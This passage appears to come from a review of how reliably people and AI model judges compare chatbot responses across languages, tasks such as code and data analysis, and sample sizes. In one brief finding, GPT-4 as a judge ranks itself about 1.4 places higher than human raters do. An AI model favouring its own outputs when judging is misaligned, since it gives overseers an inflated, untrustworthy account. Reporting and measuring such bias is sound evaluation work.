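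In the Chinese data, two of the three students agreed with each of six model judges more often than with either of the other students. This could be because the judges were more consistent, and does not show that their judgements were better. Suppose each pair has one common preference, which people follow 88% of the time and judges 97% of the time. Two people will then agree on 79% of pairs, and a person and a judge on 86%, which is close to what Jin and colleagues found. The judges agreed with one another on 90% to 96% of pairs, but models with similar training may share the same mistakes, so their matching verdicts cannot be counted as six independent ones.

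MENLO is a harder test because all its responses came from strong models. The best judge without special training, GPT-4.1, matched the human result (a win, a loss or a tie) on 59% of pairs. Another model reached 63% after training on part of the dataset. A smaller trained judge ranged from 38% in Bengali to 82% in Turkish. But the test set has only about 38 pairs per language, so even if the judge were equally good in all 47 languages, with a true rate of 60%, chance alone would typically spread the scores from about 42% to 78%.

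Trained judges can also pick the right winner but greatly overstate the margin. Whitehouse and colleagues used one of their trained judges to improve a small model, then asked native speakers of ten language varieties to compare its answers before and after. People preferred the new answers in 56% of pairs and the old ones in 35%. For a second trained judge, on the same varieties, the shares were 70% and 10%. On the five-point scale, the improvement was 0.36 points according to people and 0.86 according to the judge. The researchers suspect that judges reward a caricature of how native speakers write.

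For the least-served languages, there may be only a small sample of ratings to check a model judge against. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (Arabov and Khaybullina, 2026) compared scores from model judges and native speakers for texts in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the texts in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.33 and 0.46 for grammar and coherence, but only 0.16 for the correctness of the language.

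Arabov and Khaybullina conclude that native speakers are still necessary, and even the higher correlations are weak enough to justify that. The contrast with language correctness is less certain. The published significance level is consistent with a sample of about 100 texts, and a sample of that size leaves each correlation uncertain by about 0.2 either way.

### Do the same models win?

The human votes from *PARIKSHA* produce a separate ranking for each of the ten Indian languages. GPT-4o came first in seven and Meta's Llama 3 70B in the other three:

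| Language | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o's lead | Implied win rate for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 1551 ± 19 | 1444 ± 13 | 107 | 65% |
| Gujarati | 1399 ± 16 | 1360 ± 13 | 39 | 56% |
| Hindi | 1607 ± 16 | 1457 ± 11 | 150 | 70% |
| Kannada | 1337 ± 17 | 1420 ± 18 | −83 | 38% |
| Malayalam | 1332 ± 14 | 1271 ± 11 | 61 | 59% |
| Marathi | 1416 ± 17 | 1279 ± 15 | 137 | 69% |
| Odia | 1371 ± 15 | 1303 ± 12 | 68 | 60% |
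| Punjabi | 1315 ± 14 | 1308 ± 14 | 7 | 51% |
| Tamil | 1287 ± 12 | 1342 ± 12 | −55 | 42% |
| Telugu | 1294 ± 12 | 1313 ± 12 | −19 | 47% |

The last column assumes Arena's 400-point scale. Only the leads are comparable between rows, because Watts and colleagues set the weakest common reference model, Llama 2 7B, to 800 in every language. A model that scores 1,400 in Marathi doesn't necessarily write as well as one that scores 1,400 in Kannada.

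The published margins of error overlap in Punjabi and Telugu, so the order there is uncertain. The margins are also too narrow, because they come from resampling the votes as if every comparison were independent. Each language has only 20 prompts, and GPT-4o wrote one answer to each. If one of its Kannada answers was poor, that answer probably lost to most of its 13 opponents, and counting those losses separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

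If a model's win rate against the field had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across prompts, its average over 20 prompts would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. For evenly matched models, that is equivalent to nearly 80 points of score, about the size of Llama's lead in Kannada. GPT-4o's leads in Hindi and Marathi are more convincing.

Ten models competed in every language, which makes 45 pairs of models. A count from the published human rankings shows that two languages agree on the order of about 41 of these pairs on average. Most of the disagreements involve models ranked close together, such as the three weak models that each come last in some languages. GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 are the top three of the ten in seven languages. Navarasa, a model adapted for Indian languages, ranks above GPT-4 in Odia, Tamil and Telugu.

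Replacing the human votes with GPT-4's changes the order by a similar amount. Within one language, the human and GPT-4 rankings agree on about 42 of the 45 pairs of models. Some of the disagreement is systematic, because GPT-4 ranked itself an average of 1.4 places higher than people did.

Models built for particular languages changed rank more between languages. SamwaadLLM, another Indian model, came third of 20 in Hindi but ninth of 14 in Odia and Tamil. Someone choosing an assistant for Tamil speakers would therefore learn little from SamwaadLLM's Hindi rank.

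Such changes arise partly because a model behaves differently in different languages. Yoon and colleagues show this with a single judge. They trained two versions of a small Qwen3 model that differed in only 20,000 training examples, which were safety examples in English for one version and ordinary instructions in several languages for the other. They then tested both versions on harmless requests that sound dangerous, translated from English.

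GPT-5-mini preferred the version without safety training in 57.9% of English comparisons, but in only 39.5% to 43.8% of those in Arabic, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the safety training, which had less effect outside English and so did less damage there to helpful answers. No people voted in this experiment, so it measured only GPT-5-mini's preferences as a judge. The pattern reversed in the larger Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, where the judge was more likely in other languages than in English to prefer the versions with safety behaviour removed.

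### What else changes with the language

When a study finds lower agreement in one language, the language is usually one of several things that differ. Different companies may have managed the raters, as in HelpSteer3, and given them different advice about using the scale.

Prompts also change in translation. Ogunremi and colleagues had language experts review 200 machine-translated questions and answers in each language, and 72% needed editing. The share ranged from 43% in Turkish to 86% in Chinese. The team corrected these translations before using them as a test. In a study that skipped this step, Chinese raters would see more garbled questions than Turkish raters and would more often have to guess what the user wanted.

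Speech adds another difficulty. Native speakers rated the intelligibility of the synthetic voices at 4.9 out of 5 in Spanish and 2.4 in Hebrew. A model that misheard a Hebrew question might give a sensible answer to a different question.

Writing new prompts in each language avoids bad translation, but the questions then differ between languages. *PARIKSHA*'s cultural prompts cover different customs and histories in each language, so a change in the ranking between Telugu and Kannada could come from the topics. A public leaderboard that divides its votes by language has the same problem, because French and Japanese users ask different questions.

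The quality of the models can raise or lower agreement between raters. Nearly everyone will choose a model that writes the language well over one that produces nonsense, but if both produce nonsense, one rater will call a tie and another will pick the response with a few usable words. Raters in Odia and Tamil told Watts and colleagues that frequent grammatical mistakes made the responses hard to read. Yoon and colleagues left Korean out of their experiment with the small Qwen3 models because the Korean text was too garbled to compare.

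People who speak the same language can also expect different things. *Computadora* and *ordenador* both mean "computer", but a rater from Madrid may find the first foreign and a rater from Mexico City the second. If a study recruits from both cities, its raters may disagree about a response's tone even when they are all careful. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore treat Mexican and European Spanish as separate varieties, each with local raters.

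Models sometimes reply in the wrong language. Suppose a user asks a question in Bengali, and one model answers correctly in English while the other gives a vaguer answer in Bengali. A bilingual rater may choose the English answer, which a rater who reads little English can't properly assess. The same problem arises with scripts when someone types Hindi in Latin letters and gets a reply in Devanagari, its usual script. Without instructions on how to treat these replies, raters will each make their own rule.

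Some languages have very few raters. Ogunremi and colleagues could afford human judgements of the models in only eight of their 23 languages, and found nobody to rate the Czech recordings. When a language has only two or three raters, one strict or hurried rater can make all the judgements in that language look unreliable.

### A design that would isolate language

To find out whether language itself affects agreement, a study would have to hold everything else as constant as possible. To compare English and Hindi, for example, researchers would start with prompts that make sense in both languages and have professional translators prepare and check each version. They would use one company to recruit people who read both languages well, and keep the pay, instructions and answer options the same.

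Each rater would judge a random half of the prompts in English and the other half in Hindi. Nobody would see the same pair in both languages, so raters couldn't repeat a remembered choice. Several raters would judge each pair in each language. Comparing agreement among the same people in two languages removes most of the differences in education, taste and effort that complicate the studies above.

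In one of the study's two parts, translators would turn each pair of responses into the other language, so that English and Hindi readers compared the same content. Half of the pairs should start in English and half in Hindi, so that the awkward translations aren't all in one language. If agreement were lower in Hindi, the cause would have to be either reading and judging in Hindi or something lost in translation.

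In the other part, the same models would write new answers to every prompt in each language. If agreement were equal across languages on the translated responses but lower on the new Hindi ones, the cause would be the models' Hindi rather than the raters. This part would also show whether the same model wins in each language on the same questions.

Researchers should show some pairs to the same raters again a few weeks later, to test whether people are less consistent with themselves in one language than in another. They should publish every vote, including ties and "both are bad", and calculate agreement before removing any votes.

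The study would need to be fairly large. With 1,000 pairs in each language, two raters per pair and agreement of about 70%, the difference in agreement between two languages would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. Most of the differences between languages in the MENLO data are probably smaller than that.

Bilingual raters may not judge as other Hindi speakers would. Hindi speakers who read English comfortably are likely to be better educated and more used to English phrasing, and may forgive a stilted sentence that others would reject. To check for this, a second group who use only Hindi could judge the same Hindi pairs. Prompts about local culture would need a separate analysis, since a question about Telugu birth customs has no real English equivalent and translating it would change who can judge the answer.

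## How does reliability vary with the task?

Studies of different tasks usually also differ in their raters, instructions and models, so a difference in agreement may have little to do with the task. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem by having one pool of 16 experts compare research reports on many topics under the same rules. The experts agreed more often on reports about law and science than on reports about the arts, but the difference was modest.

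### Research reports by topic

The reports came from AI systems that search the web repeatedly and then write a long answer with citations. Three of 16 experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and each expert had to choose one report. All 16 had at least a master's degree and had matched the researchers' own choices on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. They were told to read both reports in full, to allow 10 to 15 minutes, and to choose a report that answered the question better over one that was more complete or better organised.

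Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. OpenAI's paid raters agreed about as often on short summaries in 2020 (72–73%) with less training and time, but the experts probably had harder pairs to judge. Human reviewers and a language model had already removed reports with evident factual errors or muddled citations, and the experts saw only the two best reports on each question.

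| Topic | Fleiss' kappa | Implied raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% |
| All topics | 0.428 | 71% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% |

The last column assumes chance agreement of 50%, which makes raw agreement (1 + κ)/2. For all topics together, this gives the published 71.4%. The kappas for law and the arts imply that two experts disagreed on about 25% of law pairs and 33% of arts pairs, a smaller difference than that between the kappas.

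Lv and colleagues give no margins of error for single topics. The margin for the overall kappa is ±0.016, and it would be wider for a single topic, which has fewer pairs. With only 200 arts pairs, the margin for the arts kappa would be about ±0.09. The gap of 0.155 between the arts and law is well above that, so it is probably real, but the gap between the arts and daily life could easily be due to chance.

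The paper also calls 71.4% a practical upper bound for any model trained to predict the experts' choices, and concludes that its own best model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. This bound is too low because the model has to match the majority of three experts, which is more consistent than a single expert. Suppose that all experts share one preference on each pair and each follows it 82.7% of the time, so that two experts agree 71.4% of the time. A model that always identified the shared preference would match the majority 92% of the time. If the experts' tastes consistently differ instead, a model could still learn which report most of them prefer.

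### Do checkable tasks produce more agreement?

Lv and colleagues attribute the pattern to law and science being easier to verify and the arts being more subjective. Some earlier results fit this explanation. Raters in ten Indian languages agreed more about health and finance than about local culture, and raters of short stories hardly agreed at all. Kappas in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 were almost identical for code, STEM and general prompts, but the dataset's filter would have hidden most differences.

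Agreement varied more across the 11 kinds of task in *HREF*, which include brainstorming, rewriting, summarising, classification and fact-checking. It ranged from 59.5% to 74.3%. This spread is nearly twice the gap between law and the arts in the research reports, although small categories produce a wide spread by chance alone.

Tasks with checkable answers only make raters agree if one response is right, the other is wrong, and the raters can tell which is which. When both responses are right, raters choose based on style or length, as they would for a poem. When both are wrong, raters have to decide which mistake matters less.

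Agreement on checkable tasks could fall as models improve, even if the raters and the task stay the same, because fewer prompts would produce one right and one wrong response. For example, raters might agree 95% of the time when exactly one response is right and 65% of the time otherwise. If two models each solve half of the problems, independently of one another, 50% of prompts would produce such a pair, and overall agreement would be 80%. If each model solves 90% of the problems, only 18% of prompts would, and agreement would fall to about 70%.

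The filter in the research-report study had a similar effect. It removed reports with obvious errors, which experts on a checkable topic would most easily agree to reject. Without the filter, the gap between law and the arts might have been wider.

The choice of pairs can also make a seemingly subjective task look reliable. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, a study of dementia-care dialogues, reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, higher than the figure for law. Six caregivers and four specialists compared a newly trained AI caregiver with a range of alternatives, based on conversations with a simulated patient. A model judge had scored the systems in the study from 0.47 to 0.82 for quality of care, so some of the comparisons were probably one-sided.

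The raters could also see how the patient responded. The simulator marks behaviour such as crying, smiling or pushing the caregiver away. If the transcripts showed those marks, raters had some evidence of whether a kind-sounding reply had worked. Someone comparing two single messages of sympathy has no such evidence.

### Why reading code is a poor way to judge it

Running code can show whether it works, but a rater can't always tell by reading it. Suppose a user asks for a Python function that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n. One response uses `sum(range(1, n))` and the other uses `sum(range(1, n + 1))`. The first looks tidier, but Python's `range` stops just before its upper limit, so for n = 10 the function returns 45 instead of 55. Raters will notice the difference at once if they run both, but otherwise they have to know how `range` works and think to check it.

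Longer programs are much harder to run in one's head. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a photo gallery that adapts to the size of the screen. Both models' code looks reasonable, but when it runs, one page shows a neat grid of pictures and the other is worse.

Raters of generated websites also lack the time to read the code. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, collected 6,858 votes on pairs of websites from Arena, where several of them work. The median website had 1,540 lines of code in 14 files, and the median voter took 188 seconds to choose after the models had finished. A voter would have had to read about 16 lines a second to finish both sites' code in that time, so these voters must have judged mainly by using the websites.

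Even language models, which can read code quickly, miss faults in it. Chi and colleagues turned users' complaints about games that an AI had built for them into 412 requirements, such as that the player must be able to stand on platforms. The versions tested failed 323 of these requirements and met 89. A model that could read the code but not play the game identified 63% of the failed requirements, compared with 71% when it could also play. It correctly identified 91% of the met requirements without playing and 92% with playing.

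### Votes on programs that run

BigCodeArena, the site that Zhuo and colleagues built, works like Chatbot Arena and has the same four voting options, but it also runs the code that both models write. Before voting, raters can click through a web page, play a game, or edit the code and run it again. The site shows the results only when both programs have finished, so a faster model gains no advantage.

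The site began comparing ten models in February 2025 and gathered 14,123 conversations in five months. Zhuo and colleagues kept the 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two turns and in which the code had been run. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The votes may represent the public less well than the site's openness suggests. Zhuo and colleagues supplemented ordinary visitors with 15 volunteer experts, whom they required to hold conversations of at least two turns. The filter therefore favoured the volunteers' votes over those of visitors who asked one question and left. The paper also credits 15 of its own authors with annotating data, presumably the same people. Twelve of the volunteers had at least three years' experience of Python, but only two had that much experience of JavaScript or TypeScript, the main languages of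 interactive web pages. The other 13 must have benefited most from being able to run the code.

To check the votes, two experts judged 470 of the sessions again:

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First expert and original voter | 80.4% | 0.61 |
| Second expert and original voter | 86.0% | 0.72 |
| First expert and second expert | 83.2% | 0.67 |

On average, the experts agreed with the original voters as often as they agreed with each other. So there is no sign here that ordinary votes fall short of an expert standard, although some of the original voters may also have been experts.

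These are among the highest agreement figures for people comparing model responses, but they probably leave out ties. Working backwards from kappa gives a chance agreement of about 50% in each row, as expected with two possible answers. If a fifth of the answers had been ties, chance agreement would have been nearer 36%. A fairer comparison is with other studies that exclude ties, such as the 81–82% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 on MT-Bench, where most comparisons involved no code to run. Coding votes look about as reliable as those.

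Judgements of code in BigCodeArena look more reliable than the experts' judgements of research reports, at 83% against 71%. Part of the difference could come from the choice of pairs. BigCodeArena kept programs that crashed or did nothing, and almost anyone would vote against those. The experts saw only pairs of reports that had passed a quality check. Several of BigCodeArena's ten models had similar overall scores, but even evenly matched models can produce one working program and one broken one.

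Zhuo and colleagues break the results down by programming language and report that Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest win rate in Rust. Their chart includes any model with at least three sessions in a language. A model that was no better than its opponents would win all three sessions one time in eight, so the rankings for less common languages are nearly worthless unless the number of votes is also given.

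### What does running the code add?

BigCodeArena can't show whether running the code makes votes more reliable, because every vote in its final dataset came from a session in which the code had run. An experiment would need to randomly assign raters to judge the same pairs either after running the code or from the code alone, then compare how often the raters in each group agreed with one another and with the results of automatic tests. Chi and colleagues' dataset has the same limitation, because all the voters could use the websites.

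The nearest evidence comes from model judges. Zhuo and colleagues asked 15 models to predict the human votes, first from the code alone and then from the code and its output, such as printed text or a screenshot. Thirteen did better with the output. GPT-4o, for instance, rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. The exceptions were two versions of InternVL3, an open model. The larger one fell from 57.3% to 46.8%, which suggests that a judge that handles images badly can do worse with more information.

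Averaging the published results for the 13 models that improved shows where the output helped most:

| Kind of program | Average gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Diagrams | 13.7 |
| Scientific computing | 6.9 |
| Problem solving | 6.8 |
| Games | 5.4 |
| Web design | 3.4 |
| Creative coding | 2.9 |

Diagrams gain the most, probably because it is hard to picture a diagram from the text commands that draw it. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 149 diagram votes, but all 13 models improved on diagrams. Problem solving gains more than games on average in the figures from Zhuo and colleagues, although they describe its gains as smaller. The reason may be that a program that solves a problem usually prints its answer, so the judge can see whether the answer is right.

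The small gain for web design is more surprising. A screenshot doesn't show what happens when someone clicks on the page, and Chi and colleagues' results suggest that this matters.

### Websites and games

Chi and colleagues had a model click and type its way through each website for up to 30 steps, then gave a recording of the session to judge models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash predicted 65.6% of the human votes from the code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot added and 69.1% with the recording. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, did no better with the recording than with the code alone. Averaged over the judges, recordings helped most with simulations and games, where they improved accuracy by 2.8 and 1.7 points more than screenshots did.

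In a separate test on games, judges trained without the code matched 64.4% of votes when they saw only the first image of a recording, 67.8% after four images, and 69.3% after all 26. Most of what helped them predict the vote was therefore visible very early. Players may form a quick impression and stick to it, or games that start badly may stay bad.

The reliability of the website votes is unknown because each pair has only one vote. If voters were as consistent as BigCodeArena's experts, a perfect judge would match about 91% of single votes, and the best current judges would have much room to improve. If voters often chose almost at random, 69% might be close to the limit. Collecting a second vote on a few hundred pairs would show which case is closer to the truth.

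The selection of pairs could raise or lower agreement. Chi and colleagues removed ties, which tend to be hard to judge, and pairs in which a website had failed to build, which would have been easy. They kept only votes cast between one and ten minutes after the websites were ready, which excludes people who barely looked. They also left out voters in the European Union, Britain and a few other European countries, so the votes don't cover all of Arena's users.

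The information available to a judge also affects what a model learns from it. Chi and colleagues trained two copies of a small model to build websites, one with a reward model that scored websites from their code and the other with a reward model that scored them from recordings. The copy trained with recordings wrote 35.7% less code, and 88.5% of its websites built successfully, compared with 81.3% for the other copy. Reward models given only code tend to favour longer code, even though they are trained on votes from people who judged the finished website.

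### Preferred code, correct code and faster programmers

As in the leap-year example, raters can agree in preferring an incorrect program. For instance, a website can look finished but lose the order when a customer presses "buy".

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), which introduced the CodeFavor family of code-judging models, tested developers more directly by having them compare pairs of programs when the researchers already knew which was better. The developers spent an average of 23.4 person-minutes on each task but left between 15.1% and 40.3% of tasks unsolved, depending on the quality they were judging. They judged correctness better than the models of the time did, but were worse at judging qualities such as security and efficiency, which a quick trial run seldom reveals.

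The median Arena voter spends three minutes on two entire websites. Most voters can't be checking for security holes in that time, so a high win rate for a coding model is very weak evidence that its code is safe.

*The RealHumanEval* (2024) examined whether programmers get more done with the model they like. It gave 243 programmers coding tasks and help from one of several models, either as automatic suggestions or in a chat window. Models with higher scores on standard coding tests made people more productive, although large differences in scores did not bring proportionate gains. But signs of preference, such as how often programmers accepted a suggestion, did not correlate with how well they performed. Accepting a suggestion isn't a pairwise preference judgement, since only one is on offer, but the result shows that how much programmers like a piece of code at first sight can differ from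 how much it helps them.

*Copilot Arena* (2025) came closer to a pairwise test during real work. It offered programmers two completions from different models inside their code editor and recorded which one they chose. The ranking based on more than 11,000 choices differed from those of existing tests, and the researchers attributed the difference to more realistic tasks. That is plausible, since someone completing a line in a half-written file wants something different from someone who asks a chatbot for a whole program. But the study doesn't show which ranking better predicts finished, working software. All three studies used models that are now well out of date, so they are better evidence of how people judge code than of how well current models write it.

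### Data analysis

Judging a data analysis combines the problems of judging code and judging long reports. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) invited people to upload their own data and a question about it. Two models then carried out the whole analysis, taking about 12 minutes on average, and each produced a report with text, tables and charts. PDF reports averaged 13 pages. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models, and Claude Opus 5 came first.

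As on Arena, each pair got one vote, so there are no figures for agreement between people. Users could give reasons, and did for 1,751 votes. They ticked "more complete" for 61% of these, "more accurate" for 49%, "better charts" for 32% and "faster" for 11%. The top-ranked model changed with the reason, and among votes that cited accuracy, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above Claude Opus 5.

Accuracy is the hardest of these for a user to judge, because someone who asks a model for a statistical analysis may not be able to check it easily. The number of charts is easier to see. Sun and colleagues found that reports with more figures and more tables won more often, even after controlling for length and for which model wrote them. Length made no clear difference after controlling for the other features. The result for figures and tables doesn't prove that they win votes, because a thorough analysis tends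 to need more of them.

Sun and colleagues also gave 500 of the pairs to three model judges, which agreed with the human vote 66% to 67% of the time. In this sample, people chose the report with more figures in 69.7% of pairs, while the judges chose it in an average of 56.7%. Sun and colleagues treat this as a major difference between human and model preferences.

The full set of votes casts doubt on this gap between people and judges. Across all 2,038 comparisons, people chose the report with more figures only 57.2% of the time, almost exactly the judges' rate. People also preferred the report with more pages in 68.9% of the sampled pairs but in only 50.4% of all pairs. Differences this large are very unlikely in a random sample of 500. Either the sample was unusual or the two calculations used different sets of reports, and until that is clear, the gap is not a safe finding.

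In 37 pairs, the model judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in 15 of these pairs (40.5%), while the three model judges chose it in 25 to 29. Sun and colleagues conclude that people give more weight to presentation and models to statistical justification.

With 37 pairs, the human figure could plausibly be from about 25% to 56%, which is compatible with people choosing either report equally often. The comparison is also partly circular, because the judges tended to prefer the report that they themselves had decided was more correct. Having statisticians check the 37 pairs independently would take a modest amount of work and make the result much more convincing.

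The judges' rankings of the 12 models matched the human ranking only loosely, with rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.64. Some of the mismatch is noise, because each model appears in about 83 of the 500 comparisons on average, which leaves its win rate uncertain by around 11 percentage points. Two separate groups of human voters might not have produced very similar rankings either.

### Developers' own tests by task

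AI companies also run head-to-head tests to find out where a new model has improved, and Anthropic's Claude 3 model card (2024) describes one. Raters chatted with the models and picked the better of two responses at each turn, following instructions written for the task. They preferred Claude 3 Sonnet to Anthropic's older models for coding, writing, questions about long documents and non-English conversation. Specialists in fields such as finance, medicine and philosophy preferred it 60% to 80% of the time.

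The improvement therefore looks far larger in some fields than in others, but win rates also depend on how reliable the raters are in each field. Suppose that the new model gives the better response to 80% of prompts in both coding and creative writing. If coding raters recognise the better response 90% of the time, the new model's win rate will be

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

If writing raters recognise it only 80% of the time, the win rate will be

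0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

A reader would conclude that the model had improved more at coding, when only the raters differed. The same problem arises in non-English conversation if the company has fewer or less experienced raters in some languages. If the company had two or three people judge a sample of the pairs in each task and published how often they agreed, readers could see how much of the difference between win rates could come from the raters.

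## How should a comparison be designed, and how many judgements does it need?

The number of votes a comparison needs depends mostly on how close the two models are. A few dozen votes are enough to tell a 75% win rate from an even contest, but detecting a 51% win rate takes tens of thousands. A comparison also needs more votes if its raters are inconsistent or if it reuses the same few raters or prompts.

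### Telling a win rate from 50%

Suppose raters choose between models A and B on n different prompts, with no ties, and each vote is independent. Even if the models are equally good, A's win rate will usually differ from 50% by chance. The typical size of this error, its standard deviation, is √(0.25/n), or five percentage points for 100 votes.

A test at the 5% significance level declares a winner only if the observed win rate is at least 1.96 standard deviations from 50%. Equally good models will produce such a result one time in 20. The researcher also wants a high chance of detecting a real difference, and 90% is a common target, known as 90% power. To reach it, the true win rate must lie another 1.28 standard deviations beyond the threshold, because luck drags a result down by more than that only 10% of the time. The preference margin δ, which is the distance of the true win rate from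 50%, must therefore be

δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × √(0.25/n)

Solving for n gives

n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.25 / δ² = 2.63/δ²

| True win rate | Gap on Arena's scale | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 191 points | 42 |
| 60% | 70 points | 260 |
| 56% | 42 points | 730 |
| 55% | 35 points | 1,050 |
| 52% | 14 points | 6,600 |
| 51% | 7 points | 26,300 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. The margin in the last row is roughly the gap between Arena's top two text models in November 2026. Votes comparing either model with others also help Arena separate the two, although each helps less than a vote comparing them directly.

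*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses the same formula and recommends starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In its example, A wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, so the full study needs about 731. But with only 50 votes, the true win rate could plausibly be between about 42% and 70%. If it is 70%, 66 votes would be enough, and if it is 51%, 731 would be far too few. It is safer to decide in advance what difference would matter. A company that would switch models only for a win rate of at least 55% should plan for about 1,050 votes, whatever the pilot shows.

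### How common are near-ties?

Lee examined 34 model pairs on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes each. Six of them (17.6%) had win rates within 10 points of even. The median margin among those six was 7.2 points, a difference that takes about 500 votes to detect. On BigCodeArena, where raters can run the code, 27 of 66 pairs (41%) were within 10 points of even.

Lee takes the higher figure as a sign that code is hard to judge even when people can run it. The comparison is weak, because the BigCodeArena pairs needed only ten votes to be included. A model that would win 70% of the time in the long run has a 34% chance of winning between four and six votes out of ten, and the pair would then count as a near-tie. The share of near-ties also depends on which models a site pairs up, and a site that compares only leading models will have more near-ties, whatever the task.

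The published margins don't support Lee's argument that carefully chosen prompts, like the 80 in MT-Bench, make differences easier to detect. The median margin was 28.5 points on MT-Bench and 32.1 on Arena, and three of the 15 MT-Bench pairs (20%) were near-ties.

Lee's other evidence is that, for the same models, results varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena as on MT-Bench. However, almost every Arena prompt had a single vote, so a rater's mistake can't be told apart from a real difference between prompts. MT-Bench often has several votes per prompt, so the two can be separated. Choosing prompts on which models differ may well save votes, but the result then applies only to those prompts, not to users' prompts in general.

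### An inconclusive result does not show equality

If model A's true win rate against model B is 56%, a significance test on 100 votes will detect the difference only about 22% of the time. With 500 votes, the test would still miss it nearly a quarter of the time.

To show that two models are about equal, a researcher has to decide how small a difference counts as equal, then collect enough votes to rule out a larger one. If A wins 52 votes out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 62%, which rules out very little. If it wins 5,020 out of 10,000, the interval is about 49% to 51%, which most people would call a draw. Models that are about equal overall may still differ by task, with one better at code and the other at writing letters.

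### What rater error costs

The win rates in the table are the ones that raters actually produce, so they already include mistakes. To work out what the mistakes cost, suppose that one response in each pair is better and that each vote goes to the wrong one with probability ε. If A gives the better response to a share p of the prompts, and δ is p − 0.5, then A's win rate is

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = 0.5 + (1 − 2ε)δ

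With an error rate of ε, the win rate's margin over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so the number of votes needed is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ε)². If the error rate is 20%, a 56% win rate becomes 53.6%, and the study needs about 2,030 votes instead of 730, or 2.8 times as many.

Nobody can observe ε directly, but under these assumptions it follows from the raw agreement between two raters, a = (1 − ε)² + ε². Rearranging gives (1 − 2ε)² = 2a − 1, and the number of votes therefore grows by 1/(2a − 1):

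| Raw agreement between two raters | Implied error rate | Votes needed, compared with perfect raters |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 10% | 1.6 times |
| 73% | 16% | 2.2 times |
| 68% | 20% | 2.8 times |
| 58% | 30% | 6.3 times |

When both answers are equally common, 2a − 1 is also the chance-corrected agreement, or kappa. With a kappa of 0.5, a study therefore needs about twice as many votes as it would with perfect raters.

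If raters disagree because their tastes differ, rather than because they make errors, the extra votes are still necessary. More training or better pay would not reduce the number needed unless it led raters to share the same tastes.

### One vote per pair or three?

A researcher worried about mistakes might ask three people to judge each pair and keep the majority choice. With an error rate of 20% per vote, the majority is wrong if two or three of them are wrong:

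3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

At that error rate the study needs about 1.6 times as many prompts as it would with perfect raters. Each prompt takes three votes, so the total is about 4.8 times the error-free number, compared with 2.8 times for single votes. For a true margin of six points:

| Design | Prompts | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per pair | 2,030 | 2,030 |
| Majority of three | 1,165 | 3,490 |

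Averaging the three votes instead of taking the majority hardly changes these totals.

At any error rate ε, votes are better used on new prompts than on repeat judgements of the same prompts. Taking the majority of three votes per prompt multiplies the margin by 1 + 2ε(1 − ε), which never exceeds 1.5. Using the same number of votes to judge three times as many prompts once each divides the random error by √3, or about 1.73. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, applied the same inequality to the related problem of using human labels to decide which of two classifiers (programs that sort items into two classes) is more accurate. They proved that one label per item is best when the total number of labels is large, and there was no exception when it is small in a search through more than four billion combinations of settings.

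*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same with real ratings of translations. Rankings were consistently more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two.

Repeat votes can still save money when prompts are expensive. At a 20% error rate, three votes per pair are cheaper than single votes once preparing a prompt and its two responses costs more than about 1.7 times as much as one judgement. That could easily happen if a doctor writes each prompt and crowdworkers judge the responses.

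The best design also depends on the metric. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated tests of how well two models match human ratings. Collecting more items worked better when the metric counted which model came closer on each item, but collecting more ratings per item worked better when it measured the average distance from the human ratings. That makes sense, since a single rating can't show how much opinions on an item vary.

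Repeat judgements are also worthwhile when each label has to be right, as in a test set for model judges, because adding prompts doesn't correct existing labels. In this example, a single vote is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three 10.4% and a majority of five 5.8%.

For training data, the evidence is mixed on whether to collect many labels per item or single labels on more items. Dorner and Hardt cite an experiment with decision trees, an older kind of model, in which many labels per item did better when labels were very noisy. They also cite an experiment on fine-tuning language models in which single labels on more items did better.

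A ranking study can measure rater agreement and still cover nearly as many pairs by collecting one vote on most pairs and a second on a random few hundred. With 300 repeated pairs, the agreement rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points, which is precise enough to estimate how much rater error weakens the results.

### When votes are not independent

A rater who likes long answers will keep choosing the more talkative model, so that person's hundredth vote adds much less information than a new person's first. If each rater casts m votes, and any two votes by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, then n votes are worth only

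n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

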